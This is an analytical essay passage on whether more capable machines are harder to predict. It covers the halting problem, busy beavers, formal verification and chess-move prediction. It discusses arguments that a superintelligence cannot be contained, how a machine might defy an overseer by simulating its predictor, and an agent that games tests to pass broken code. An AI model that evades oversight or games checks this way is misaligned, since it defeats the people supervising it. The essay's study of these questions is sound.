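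The problem is easy for someone who has the Manchester programme, because an ordinary person could do all the machine's computing by hand. Most of the computer's instructions took 1.8 milliseconds, so it could carry out about 1,100 of them in two seconds. A clerk with a copy of the programme who spent a minute on each instruction would have the reply in under a day.

Even if no observer can work out so small a programme, a far more complicated machine need not be harder to work out. If the programme was a cipher, its designer meant it to resist analysis, and a more complicated machine that nobody designed to be obscure could be easier. Copeland and Proudfoot respond to an argument of the same form, now known as "Turing's wager", that describing the brain mathematically would take well over a thousand years. They show that this conclusion doesn't follow.

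The history of Tunny supports them. The model the Germans used had twelve wheels, two of which made five of the others move irregularly. Its engineers presumably thought this made it more secure, but it created the weakness that British codebreakers exploited. Donald Michie, who had worked on breaking Tunny, later judged that the British would almost certainly never have broken a ten-wheel version, so in this case the machine with more parts was more predictable.

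### If the machine outgrows the predictor

A better argument for the popular claim compares the machine with whoever is predicting it. Suppose the machine carries out *M* operations before it acts, and the predictor can carry out *P* in the same time. If the predictor needs *c* operations to imitate each of the machine's, the prediction takes *cM/P* times as long as the machine does. If *P* stays fixed, as it does for an unaided human brain, and *M* doubles every year, a predictor that only just keeps pace today will be about a thousand times too slow in ten years.

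This assumes that the predictor can't take a shortcut, but sometimes there is one. Turing's clicking wheel returns to the same place every three seconds, so anyone can work out where it will be after a million seconds by dividing a million by three and taking the remainder. We can also sometimes predict something about a program's result without a shortcut for predicting its individual steps. For example, we can know that a sorting program will put a list in alphabetical order without following each step.

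In general, though, a predictor can't count on a shortcut. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) defines predicting a computation as finding its result faster than the machine does. It proves that nobody can do this much faster for a universal machine, meaning one that can run any program. Some problems are known to need at least a certain amount of time, whatever the method, and a universal machine can run the program for such a problem with little loss of speed. If someone could get the universal machine's results much faster, they could solve the problem in less than the minimum time, which is a contradiction. The proof leaves open only a speed-up by a factor that grows very slowly with the size of the problem.

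The theorem rules out a shortcut that works for every program, but a particular program may still have one. The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured, but did not prove, that most systems have no shortcut, a property he called computational irreducibility.

Language models do have partial shortcuts, which companies use to save time. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and a larger one checks the guesses all at once, keeping those that fit its own probabilities. Bozorgkhoo and Molybog (2026), in *Speculative Decoding Scaling Laws (SDSL)*, paired small models with 125 million to 4 billion weights with larger ones with 13 to 110 billion. The larger model accepted between 52% and 79% of the guesses, depending on the pair.

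If *M* determined predictability, a given small model should predict a larger model less accurately as the larger one improves. Bozorgkhoo and Molybog found no such consistent trend. The 13-billion-weight OPT model accepted 60% of their smallest predictor's guesses, and the 66-billion-weight version accepted 71%. In another family, Qwen1.5, the rate was 60% for the 14-billion-weight model and 52% for the 110-billion-weight one. The quality of the predictor mattered much more, and better small models had more guesses accepted by every larger model.

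The small model predicts one token at a time, and the larger model corrects its mistakes as they occur. If each prediction had an independent 70% chance of being accepted, 20 in a row would be accepted only about once in 1,250 attempts. The experiment also used everyday sentence completions, in which many words are probably easy to predict. So a small model can predict many of a larger model's next tokens without being able to predict a whole answer.

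### Turing's reply: use a bigger computer

The argument also assumes that the predictor's computing power stays fixed, but people can use computers to predict computers. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) notes that even where there is no shortcut, a faster computer can carry out the same steps sooner. *Scaling Laws for Speculative Decoding* (2025) found that small models get better at guessing a larger model's output as they get bigger and train on more data, although the gains from data diminished beyond about 50 billion tokens. In the formula above, if *P* doubles every year along with *M*, the predictor falls no further behind.

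This reply follows from Turing's view that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate another. He also suggested in the 1950 paper that a machine might predict the effect of changes to its own structure.

Turing considered how big the imitating computer would have to be in a letter to the computer scientist Beatrice Worsley dated 11 June 1951. The letter is printed in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024). With the simplest method, the size of the imitating machine grows exponentially with the size of the machine it imitates. For a machine with 1,000 bits of storage, that could mean a table with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows. If there were no better method, even slightly larger machines would soon be impractical to imitate. But Turing thought Worsley's methods could probably reduce the exponential to "a multiplicative factor". A machine twice as large would then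 need an imitating machine only twice as large.

In another letter to Worsley from about the same time, Turing wrote that a suitably larger and faster version of the Manchester computer could in principle calculate the behaviour of a mechanism built from neurons, as long as what people know about neurons can be expressed as probabilities. He then corrected this to "random samples of its behaviour". The same limit applies to a chatbot or agent that picks its tokens at random. Someone who ran a copy a hundred times and saw it delete a certain file in three of the runs would know roughly how often to expect this, but not whether the next run would delete the file.

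Turing also admitted in that letter that imitating a brain might take more storage than people would ever have. Even with enough storage, the reply works only for someone who has the machine's program, knows what inputs the machine will receive, has the resources to run a copy, and gets the result before the real machine acts. A company that tests a copy of its email agent today, for example, can't test it on emails that nobody has written yet.

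The stronger argument still has some force when the one trying to predict the machine is an unaided person, or an outsider who can't get a copy, but much less when it is a company with the weights and plenty of computers. Whether more computing power makes a machine less predictable therefore depends partly on who gets the computing power.

### What Turing's remarks do support

Turing came closest to linking ability with unpredictability in his 1951 lecture on a "heretical theory". He said that a mathematician's danger of making mistakes is an "unavoidable corollary" of the power to hit on an entirely new method now and then. His only evidence was his observation that the most reliable people don't usually find really new methods. He expected thinking machines to be similar, sometimes making mistakes and sometimes producing new and very interesting statements.

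If he was right, a machine that can find new methods will be harder to predict, in its successes as well as its errors. But Turing didn't think that more machinery alone would produce this ability. In the same lecture he said that a sufficiently elaborate machine could do well on any range of tests, yet would give itself away by "making the same sort of mistake over and over again". Such a machine would fail fairly predictably. He thought a machine that learned from experience would be much more impressive.

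Turing's remarks support some weaker claims. Someone who knows a machine's rules still has to calculate to predict what it will do, and someone who sees only inputs and outputs may never manage to predict even a tiny programme. People who train a machine may understand little of its workings and still predict it to some extent. Turing also held that imitating a more complicated machine takes a larger computer, so predicting one in detail should take more computing power. That would make prediction impossible only if the people predicting couldn't get enough computing power, and Turing never said that they couldn't.

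## Are there mathematical limits on prediction, and do they tighten with capability?

Some questions about what a program will do can't be answered by any general method, however much computing power the predictor has. Turing proved this in *On Computable Numbers* (1936), fourteen years before he wrote about being surprised by machines. Some writers on AI risk have used his result to argue that nobody could be sure of containing a very capable machine.

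### The halting problem

A program halts if it eventually stops. A program that counts up from 1 until it reaches 10 halts, and one that counts up from 1 until it reaches a negative number runs forever. The halting problem is to find a single method that takes any program and any input and determines in finite time whether the program will halt. Running the program is not enough, because one that is still going after a year might stop the next day or never.

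To see why there is no such method, suppose that somebody has written one as a program called H. It is then easy to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program P and does the following:

1. It uses H to find out whether P halts when P's input is its own text.
2. If H's answer is yes, Contrary loops for ever.
3. If H's answer is no, Contrary halts.

When Contrary runs on its own text, it loops forever if H predicts that it will halt, and halts if H predicts that it will loop. H is wrong either way, so no program can do what H was supposed to do. The proof doesn't depend on how clever or fast H is.

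Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can always tell whether another machine will ever print a given symbol. His machines were meant to print digits forever, and the name "halting problem" came later.

### From halting to harm

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program will ever print "fire". For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that runs T on I without printing anything and then prints "fire". The new program would print "fire" exactly when T halts on I, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

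Rice's theorem shows that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no single method can always tell which are which. The theorem applies to what a program computes, not to its code. A checker can still count a program's lines, or run it for a thousand steps and observe what it does.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the same reasoning to harm. It treats a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than the brightest people, as a program that takes the state of the world as input. A perfect overseer would block this program exactly when it was going to harm people, so the overseer needs a harm-checker. But someone could write a program that runs a program T on an input I and then harms people. This program does harm only if T halts, so a perfect harm-checker would also solve the halting problem. The paper assumes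 that a superintelligence could run any program, including programs like this one, and concludes that nobody can build the perfect overseer.

The paper opens with Turing's 1950 remark about being surprised by machines. The remark fits the paper's argument poorly, because Turing could have avoided his surprise by calculating more, whereas no amount of calculation can produce a perfect test for harm.

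### What the proof leaves open

The proof rules out a method that works for every program, but people can still know what a particular program will do. If T only adds two and two, anyone can see that it will halt and that the harmful routine will run next. An overseer could also refuse to run any program where it finds such a routine, without working out whether the routine would ever run.

The overseer in the proof also has to avoid both blocking harmless programs and allowing harmful ones. A more cautious overseer could run only the programs it can prove harmless and block the rest. Rice's theorem implies that it would block some harmless programs too, but it need never let a harmful one through. Alfonseca and colleagues say that even in the best case some errors will remain in judging whether a machine is harmful. With a cautious overseer, all of these errors could be harmless programs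 that it blocked. That might still be a serious drawback, since an overseer that could prove very little about a superintelligence would hardly ever let it do anything.

The halting problem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real machine has. A deterministic machine with *b* bits of memory and no new input has at most 2*ᵇ* states. If it runs for more than 2*ᵇ* steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat itself for ever. In principle, then, someone can find out whether it halts by running it for long enough. For real machines, the practical obstacle is the time this takes. With only 300 bits, it could take 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

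Halting isn't much of a problem for a language model, because each token takes a limited amount of arithmetic and developers can cap the length of a reply. But nobody can run a copy of the model on every prompt to see what it will answer, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens.

### Very small programs that are very hard to predict

If these limits tightened as machines became more capable, very simple machines should be easy to predict. Mathematicians have in effect tested this with a puzzle called the busy beaver.

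The puzzle uses Turing machines, the simplified computers of the 1936 paper. Each machine moves along a tape one cell at a time. At each step it follows a rule for what to write in the cell, which way to move and which state to enter next. A machine with five states and two symbols needs ten rules. Each rule either halts the machine or specifies one of two symbols, one of two directions and one of five next states, which makes 21 possibilities. So there are 21¹⁰ such machines, or about 17 trillion.

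In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked about the largest number of steps, *S*(*n*), that a machine with *n* states can run on a blank tape before halting. Anyone with a general method for computing *S*(*n*) could run any *n*-state machine for that many steps and know that it would never halt if it was still going. That would solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape, which is also impossible, so no such method exists.

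People can still work out individual values. For one to four states they are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the maximum. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that it was. Many of its members were students and programmers without academic posts. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains the proof.

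Since no method works for every machine, the collaborators wrote many methods that each work for a large family of machines. They first removed duplicates and near-duplicates, which left 181,385,789 machines to analyze. To show that a machine never halts, most of their methods look for a set of situations that it can't leave and that doesn't include halting, so they don't have to follow its exact steps. None of these methods worked for thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them starts looping only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, so nobody could have discovered the loop by running it. The collaborators verified the whole argument with Coq, a program that checks proofs step by step.

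Alfonseca and colleagues used the five-state machines to support their case. About 40 were still unsolved when they wrote, and they thought it reasonable to assume that judging a superintelligence would be harder. The 2024 proof shows that people can settle particular cases even though no general method exists. But settling the five-state machines took decades, even though each has only ten rules, and six-state machines are much harder. The longest-running six-state machine found so far halts after more steps than an exponential tower of twos whose height is a tower of 65,536 twos.

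Whether some slightly larger machines halt depends on famous problems in mathematics. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, that is, if some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. A 744-state machine halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, is false. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with the AI model Claude. The proof implies that the 744-state machine will never halt, which nobody could have learned by running it. Another machine, with 748 states, halts only if the standard axioms of mathematics contradict each other. If they are consistent, the machine runs for ever, but nobody can prove this from the axioms alone.

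A machine with 748 states has only 1,496 rules, so the standard axioms of mathematics can fail to settle whether a program halts even when it is far simpler than an ordinary phone app. The limits do tighten in one way. As Alfonseca and colleagues note, a method that settles whether each *n*-state machine halts must become more complex without limit as *n* grows. But the hardest programs of each size cause this growth, and size is not the same as capability. For example, the five-state busy beaver champion does nothing useful, and a payroll system with a million lines can be entirely predictable.

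### Is there a quicker way than running the program?

Even when a prediction is possible, there may be no shortcut to it. Wolfram called this computational irreducibility. In his best-known example, rule 30, each row of black and white cells determines the row below it. A new cell takes the colour of the cell to its upper left if the cells directly above it and to its upper right are both white, and the opposite colour otherwise. If the first row has a single black cell, the middle column, with 1 for black and 0 for white, begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and continues to look random. Wolfram suspects that nobody can find the column's millionth cell without doing roughly as much work as computing all the rows before it.

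Rule 90 looks just as simple. A cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. But it has a shortcut, because anyone can work out a cell's colour directly from the binary digits of its row number and position. So a rule's simplicity doesn't show whether it has a shortcut.

Irreducibility concerns predicting the exact result. Someone who only wants to know what share of rule 30's middle column will be black can guess about half and be close. A system also doesn't need to be capable to be irreducible, since rule 30 has no useful abilities.

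In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the physicist Seth Lloyd proves a related result about "deciders", which can be people, animals or programs that answer yes-or-no questions. He assumes that a computer could in principle simulate how they decide, and he counts a failure to answer within *T* steps as a no. *Free agency and determinism* (2021), which restates the argument, explains that with this deadline a program can predict every decision, so the only remaining difficulty is how long the prediction takes.

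If a general predictor could always finish within *T* steps, someone could build a decider that runs the predictor on the decider's own program and then does the opposite of what it predicts, just as Contrary does with H. So any general predictor must sometimes take longer than the decider it is predicting. Deciders that try to predict themselves face the same limit, so they can't in general foresee their decisions faster than they can make them.

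This result is weaker than Lloyd sometimes suggests. He writes that predicting people takes at least as much effort "on average" as they put into deciding, but his proof shows only that a general method must sometimes take longer. A predictor who knows one decider well may need hardly any effort. Lloyd recalls studying a restaurant menu at length and always ordering the same chile rellenos, as his wife knew he would. The proof is also about the number of steps rather than the time they take, so a predictor with a faster computer can still finish first.

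Lloyd adds that "as computers and operating systems become more powerful, they become unpredictable", which is close to the view people attribute to Turing. Lloyd's examples are a thermostat, which is simple enough to predict, and a phone's operating system, which can simulate other programs and itself. But his proof applies once a machine can run any program. A phone already can, given enough memory, so the proof doesn't show that a supercomputer is less predictable than a phone.

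Computing power affects whether a machine can defy a prediction in the way the proof describes, because the machine has to run a copy of the overseer's predictor before acting. This method fails if the predictor takes more computing than the machine can do in time, but it might work if the machine has more computing power than the overseer.

### Writing programs that people can predict

Programmers can avoid writing programs as awkward as Contrary. For example, if every loop in a program repeats a number of times fixed in advance, the program is certain to halt. More generally, they can choose a property that matters and write the program so that someone can prove it has that property, an approach called formal verification. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* discusses lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents built and proved correct. One natural property to prove of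 such a program is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. A proof can establish this for every possible file, which is more than testing could ever cover.

Alfonseca and colleagues dismissed formal verification as a way to contain a superintelligence because it worked only for very restricted programs and inputs, such as train scheduling. It has since become practical for much more software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use.

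The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned the aims of these tests into mathematical statements and proved them for the compiled code, the form that a processor runs. Rocq (formerly Coq) checked the proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 points at which a test program calls the libraries. For any input under 64 megabytes (the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits), the test program will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion.

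The work took a few weeks, and the title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) indicates its scale. Claude also found and patched bugs that tests had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. So here a more capable AI made other programs more predictable.

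The guarantees cover only programs that do one thing at a time, running on a simplified model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. The libraries may still have other kinds of bugs, and Claude failed to prove some of its targets.

People still have to decide which properties to prove. Google DeepMind faced this problem when its agents verified the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app, which took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* quotes the researchers as saying that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". The researchers spent most of their effort stating what the code should do. The proof wouldn't protect a user's messages if someone added code to the app that copied them before encrypting them.

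### Why a trained network is different

It is even harder to say what to prove about a language model. "Never writes outside its own memory" has an exact meaning, but nobody has an exact definition of "never gives harmful advice". The same dosage advice might help one person and kill another.

Ordinary code also has a structure that proofs can use. A programmer who writes a loop to copy a file usually has a reason to think it will stop at the end of the file, and a proof can make that reason precise. The proof then covers every file, much as the busy-beaver proofs covered endless runs without following each step. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of weights adjusted by training, and nobody chose them to make such a proof possible. Researchers have proved narrow properties of small networks, which falls far short of proving how a chatbot will treat every possible request.

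Someone could verify the software that runs a language model and still learn little about the model's answers. A proof might show that the software multiplies the weights correctly and never crashes, but the same proof could hold whether the model gives good advice or terrible advice.

FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and outside collaborators, produces a proof that a particular model generated a particular reply, so that customers can check that a company hasn't secretly switched to a cheaper model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. Producing the proofs took about 72 times as much computing per chip as ordinary use of the model, and checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens took about 17 seconds. The proof comes after the model has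 written the reply, and it can't show that the reply is true or what the model will write next.

Developers can instead put ordinary code around the model and prove properties of that code. Suppose a coding agent can act only through a small program that refuses to open any file outside one folder. If the customer database is stored outside that folder, a proof about the program could guarantee that the agent never reads it, without anyone predicting what the agent will try to do. The guarantee would also hold for a more capable model, unless that model found a way around the program, for example by exploiting a hardware flaw that the proof assumed didn't exist. But the agent could still do anything to the files inside the folder.

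## Can anyone foresee what a better player will do?

Writers on AI risk often argue that nobody can predict the moves of something cleverer than themselves. *Cognitive uncontainability*, a page from the former AI safety website Arbital, uses the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the moves they predicted. So someone who plays worse than Deep Blue can't predict all its moves.

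This argument is valid, but it only rules out perfect prediction. Someone who predicted 95% of Deep Blue's moves might still lose every game to it, because one bad move can be enough to lose.

Arbital calls this kind of unpredictability "Vingean", after Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer. In a 1993 passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Vinge wrote that authors who tried to imagine future technology increasingly "felt an opaque wall across the future". An author can tell readers that a character is a genius, but can't describe the genius's ideas without thinking of them first.

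Yampolskiy turned the argument into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

The weak step in the proof is the inference that someone who can make the same decisions as another must be as smart. In chess this nearly holds, because only the moves count. But a patient whose doctor prescribed penicillin the last five times may correctly predict that he will prescribe it again, and still know no medicine. Yampolskiy could reply that she can't predict what he will prescribe for all his other patients. That is true, but then the proof applies only to someone who predicts every decision correctly. Yampolskiy accepts that people might still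 predict decisions better than chance.

He also concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible forever. This follows only if safety requires predicting each action. Confining an agent to one folder prevents some harms without predicting its actions.

### Sutskever and move 37

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, made a related claim at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024. He said of a future system, "The more it reasons, the more unpredictable it becomes" (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*).

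Ilya Sutskever said in his NeurIPS 2024 talk, transcribed in *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, that the deep learning people were used to was very predictable because it essentially replicated human intuition, the kind of judgement a person makes in a tenth of a second. He said that a system that reasons can get further from what a person would have guessed, and gave as evidence that the best chess programs are unpredictable to the best human players.

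Dastin illustrates the claim with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, though Sutskever didn't mention it in the talk. In 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, and its 37th move in the second game astonished the experts. AlphaGo won the game and the match. Lee had expected to win comfortably, so people failed to predict the result as well as the move. They knew AlphaGo was trying to win, but they didn't know how good it was.

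Sutskever's talk also gives a reason to expect reasoning systems to be more predictable in another way. He called current models strangely unreliable and said future ones "will not get confused". When asked whether reasoning would let a model notice and correct its own false statements, he said he thought it highly plausible. If a model multiplies two long numbers by intuition, its answer will probably be wrong, and it is hard to predict which wrong number it will give. If it works the answer out correctly, anyone with a calculator can predict that answer, even if they can't predict the model's working. We need experiments on language models, rather than evidence from chess, to find out how often longer reasoning helps in this way.

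### Predicting who will win

The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed this difference between moves and results in two blog posts in October 2008. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. In any position he would guess the same move for both, the best one he could find himself. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only his prediction of who will win.

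He also describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can confidently predict that they will arrive. He would predict the same if the friend lived across town and had to take a completely different route.

Chess ratings give a way to calculate how much easier the result becomes to predict. In the Elo system, a player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

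*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. With a 400-point advantage this is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. With 800 points it is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. If we ignore draws, *E* is also the best forecast of a win, and its average squared error is *E*(1 − *E*).

| Rating advantage | Expected score | Average squared error of the best forecast |
|---|---|---|
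| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Maia-2* that some players on the website Lichess are 2,600 rating points apart. Taken literally, the rating formula would give the weaker player about one point in every three million games. In practice the weaker player would probably score more often than that, if only because the stronger player's internet connection would sometimes fail.

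The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so skill doesn't make results predictable unless the opponent has less of it. Two equally rated beginners have an expected score of 0.5 each, and so do two equally rated chess engines. Something similar applies to AI agents if we think of the task as the opponent. A coding agent that improves will fix last year's bugs more reliably, which makes its success on them easier to predict. But if its users respond by giving it harder bugs, the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty may stay about the same, and they will be as unsure of the result as before.

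A player can also be hard to predict without being good. In the other post, *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines assigning a probability to each move Kasparov might make, then having a machine pick moves at random with those probabilities. He would find the machine as hard to predict as Kasparov, but it would sometimes make dreadful moves that Kasparov never would.

One reader objected that the machine would make those moves only if Yudkowsky had given them too high a probability. But a forecaster's probabilities can be well calibrated, meaning that they match how often things happen, and still be of little use. Someone who knows only the rules of chess might see 37 legal moves and give each a probability of 1/37. Exactly one of the 37 will be played, so the forecasts are calibrated, but a machine that used them to choose its moves would play at random. Another reader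 noted that a random player's moves are also surprising, and that the more they surprise a competent opponent, the more confident the opponent becomes of winning.

### Obvious moves, copies and extra time

Sometimes even a beginner can predict a grandmaster's next move. A grandmaster who loses a queen and can safely recapture almost certainly will. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested programs that predict human moves and found that all did better when the best move was much better than the second best.

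Someone with a copy of the player can do much better still. If a man playing against a chess engine runs the same engine on his phone, with the same settings, he can predict most or all of its moves. This doesn't refute the argument, because the man and his phone together play as well as the engine. The argument therefore applies to predictors together with their tools. A company's staff can predict some of what an AI model will do without being as clever as the model, if they can run copies of it.

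Extra time helps in the same way. A club player who spends a week on a position may find the move that a grandmaster found in three minutes. That would help people check a machine's plan before anyone carries it out, but not stop a machine that has already acted.

Often people don't need to know the exact move. Arbital notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. The novice can be sure of this because the program can only choose among legal moves. An AI agent with access to email and a bank account has far more options, and its user may not have thought of all of them.

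### Are stronger players harder to predict?

The Maia project, led by researchers at the University of Toronto, trains neural networks to predict which move a person will make in a chess position. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built the first version from games on Lichess, where the average rating was about 1525. They trained nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from the 1100s to the 1900s, each on 12 million games between players in that band.

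Stronger players were slightly easier to predict. The network trained on players rated in the 1100s was right at best 50.8% of the time, and the one trained on players in the 1900s 52.9%. Tang and colleagues replaced the nine networks with a single one, which was right 51.7% of the time for players rated up to 1600 and 53.9% for those above 2000. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest version, Maia-3, reaches 57.1% on a set of fast games by players of many levels. No predictor could reach 100%, because the same player doesn't always make the same move in the same position.

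A strong chess engine can also predict a person's moves, by assuming that the person will make the best one. Tang and colleagues tried this with Stockfish, one of the strongest engines. At its deepest setting in the test, it was right 36.9% of the time for players rated up to 1600 and 44.6% for those above 2000. Better players are easier to predict this way because they make more of the moves an engine would recommend. Mistakes are harder to foresee, since a position usually has more bad moves than good ones.

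To predict the very best players, the predictor needs to be able to calculate. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combines Maia-3 with Stockfish. Maia-3 lists the 16 moves a person would most likely make, Stockfish evaluates each one, and a small network uses both to adjust the probabilities. The system also makes a small correction for each player's style. For players rated below 2800, Carlson ran Stockfish only on the slower games, a small share of the total, so it had almost no effect on the result for the 2500–2600 group.

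| Player's rating | Maia-3 alone | Combined system |
|---|---|---|
| 2500–2600 | 62.4% | 62.5% |
| 2800–2900 | 60.8% | 62.3% |
| 2900–3000 | 59.8% | 64.1% |
| Above 3000 | 61.1% | 68.4% |

Maia-3 alone does slightly worse on the strongest players than on those rated 2500 to 2600. In the three groups above 2800, where the combined system always had Stockfish's analysis, its accuracy rises with rating, and the players above 3000 are the easiest to predict. That group has only 105 players and a larger share of slower games than the others, but in fast games alone the combined system was still right about 66% of the time. Stockfish helped most where Maia-3's top prediction was a tactical mistake that the player had avoided.

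Whether the best players are harder to predict depends on who is predicting. Someone who knows only how people usually play will miss the moves that the best players find by calculation, but someone who can calculate at least as well will find them easier to predict than weaker players. Looking ahead can even make predictions of weaker players less accurate. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let the first Maia networks search ahead, the networks' accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Carlson found a similar pattern in Go, where searching ahead helped to predict professionals but not amateurs.

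These results partly support Vinge's argument, since predicting the best players well took an engine stronger than they are. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) also supports it. Its program, Allie, learned only to predict what people do in chess games, but played as well as a grandmaster once it could also search ahead. Even without an engine, though, Maia-3 predicted the best players' moves correctly more than half the time. Its list of 16 moves included the actual move 99.7% of the time, which is less impressive given that a typical position has only about 30 legal moves.

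All these tests were about predicting people, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also compared the programs with one another, including several versions of Leela, an engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. The Maia network that imitates players rated in the 1100s chose the same move as the strongest version of Leela in 57% of positions, while Stockfish, a far better player than that network, chose the same move as Leela in only 47%.

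Yampolskiy suggests estimating surprise as proportional to the difference in intelligence between predictor and agent, but that rule would have put these two predictors in the wrong order. Maia's network is based on Leela's, and this similarity may have mattered more than skill. The positions also came from games between club players, so many of the best moves may have been easy to find. Even so, the weak network was wrong in 43% of positions, and someone who relied on it to play against Leela would soon lose.

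Leela's moves also became more like people's as it got stronger. The weakest version in the comparison matched human moves at most 26% of the time, and the strongest up to 46%. The weakest played close to randomly, so people had little chance of guessing its moves. A stronger engine more often plays good moves, which are also what its human opponent looks for. This shows that a machine's moves can become easier to guess as it gets better. It doesn't contradict Sutskever, since a top player who guesses wrong half the time still finds the engine unpredictable.

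### When is it enough to know the result?

Yudkowsky can predict that Kasparov will win because he knows that Kasparov is trying to win. Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* questioned whether this had much to do with intelligence. One pointed out that a pinball bounces unpredictably but always ends up in the hole at the bottom. Another said that a thermostat set to 20°C makes a room's temperature predictable even to someone who can't tell when the heating will come on. A third replied that someone who knew the odds of every bounce could work out where the pinball would end up without thinking about goals, but would need to know what Kasparov is aiming for to predict his result.

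The thermostat's owner knows its goal because he set it. In chess the rules define winning, and players nearly always want to win. But suppose there is a 10% chance that a gambler has paid the stronger player to lose. With an 800-point advantage, the forecast probability of a win falls from 0.99 to about 0.89, and it can't rise above 0.90 however strong the player becomes. If the player has taken the money, extra skill makes the forecast worse, because a better player can lose more reliably and better hide that the loss is deliberate.

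Predicting the result of an AI system's work has the same weakness. A user who asks an agent to fix a bug can expect a more capable agent to succeed more often, provided it is trying to fix the bug. If training has instead taught it to make the tests pass by any means, greater capability may make it better at getting broken code past them.

Even when the goal is right, a prediction of the result may leave out something people care about. As Yudkowsky says, "Kasparov wins" is true of a vast number of possible final positions. Someone who predicts the win doesn't know whether Kasparov will still have his queen, which doesn't matter in chess. But the passenger going to the airport may care whether the driver runs red lights to get there on time. Predicting the arrival is enough only if the driver's goal includes everything else that matters, or if something prevents the driver from doing harm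 on the way.

Yampolskiy quotes two writers who thought Vinge had exaggerated how little people could know about a world with superintelligent machines. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that people could at least rule out whatever the laws of physics forbid. The philosopher Nick Bostrom went further and suggested that a superintelligence would have the technology to make the world fit its values, so anyone who knew those values could predict roughly what the world would become. He thought people might be able to work out those values from what the superintelligence's creators would value, since the creators should be able to influence them.

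That would work only if the creators succeeded in giving the machine the values they intended. Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This prediction requires much less knowledge of the machine's values, because more matter and energy would help it achieve almost any final goal.

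## Does competence make an agent easier to predict from its goals?

Someone who predicts that Kasparov will win is reasoning from what he wants and how good he is at getting it. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of prediction on this kind of reasoning. In his theory, competence makes an agent easier to predict from its goals, because an incompetent agent might do almost anything instead of what would achieve them.

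### Treating a machine as if it had beliefs

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways to predict a chess computer. An engineer could take the "physical stance" and trace every electrical signal. That would work in principle, but a computer has far too many parts, so people mostly keep this method for breakdowns, such as predicting that an unplugged computer will do nothing. A programmer could take the "design stance", assume that the machine will work as designed, and follow the program's instructions. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their own designers to predict this way.

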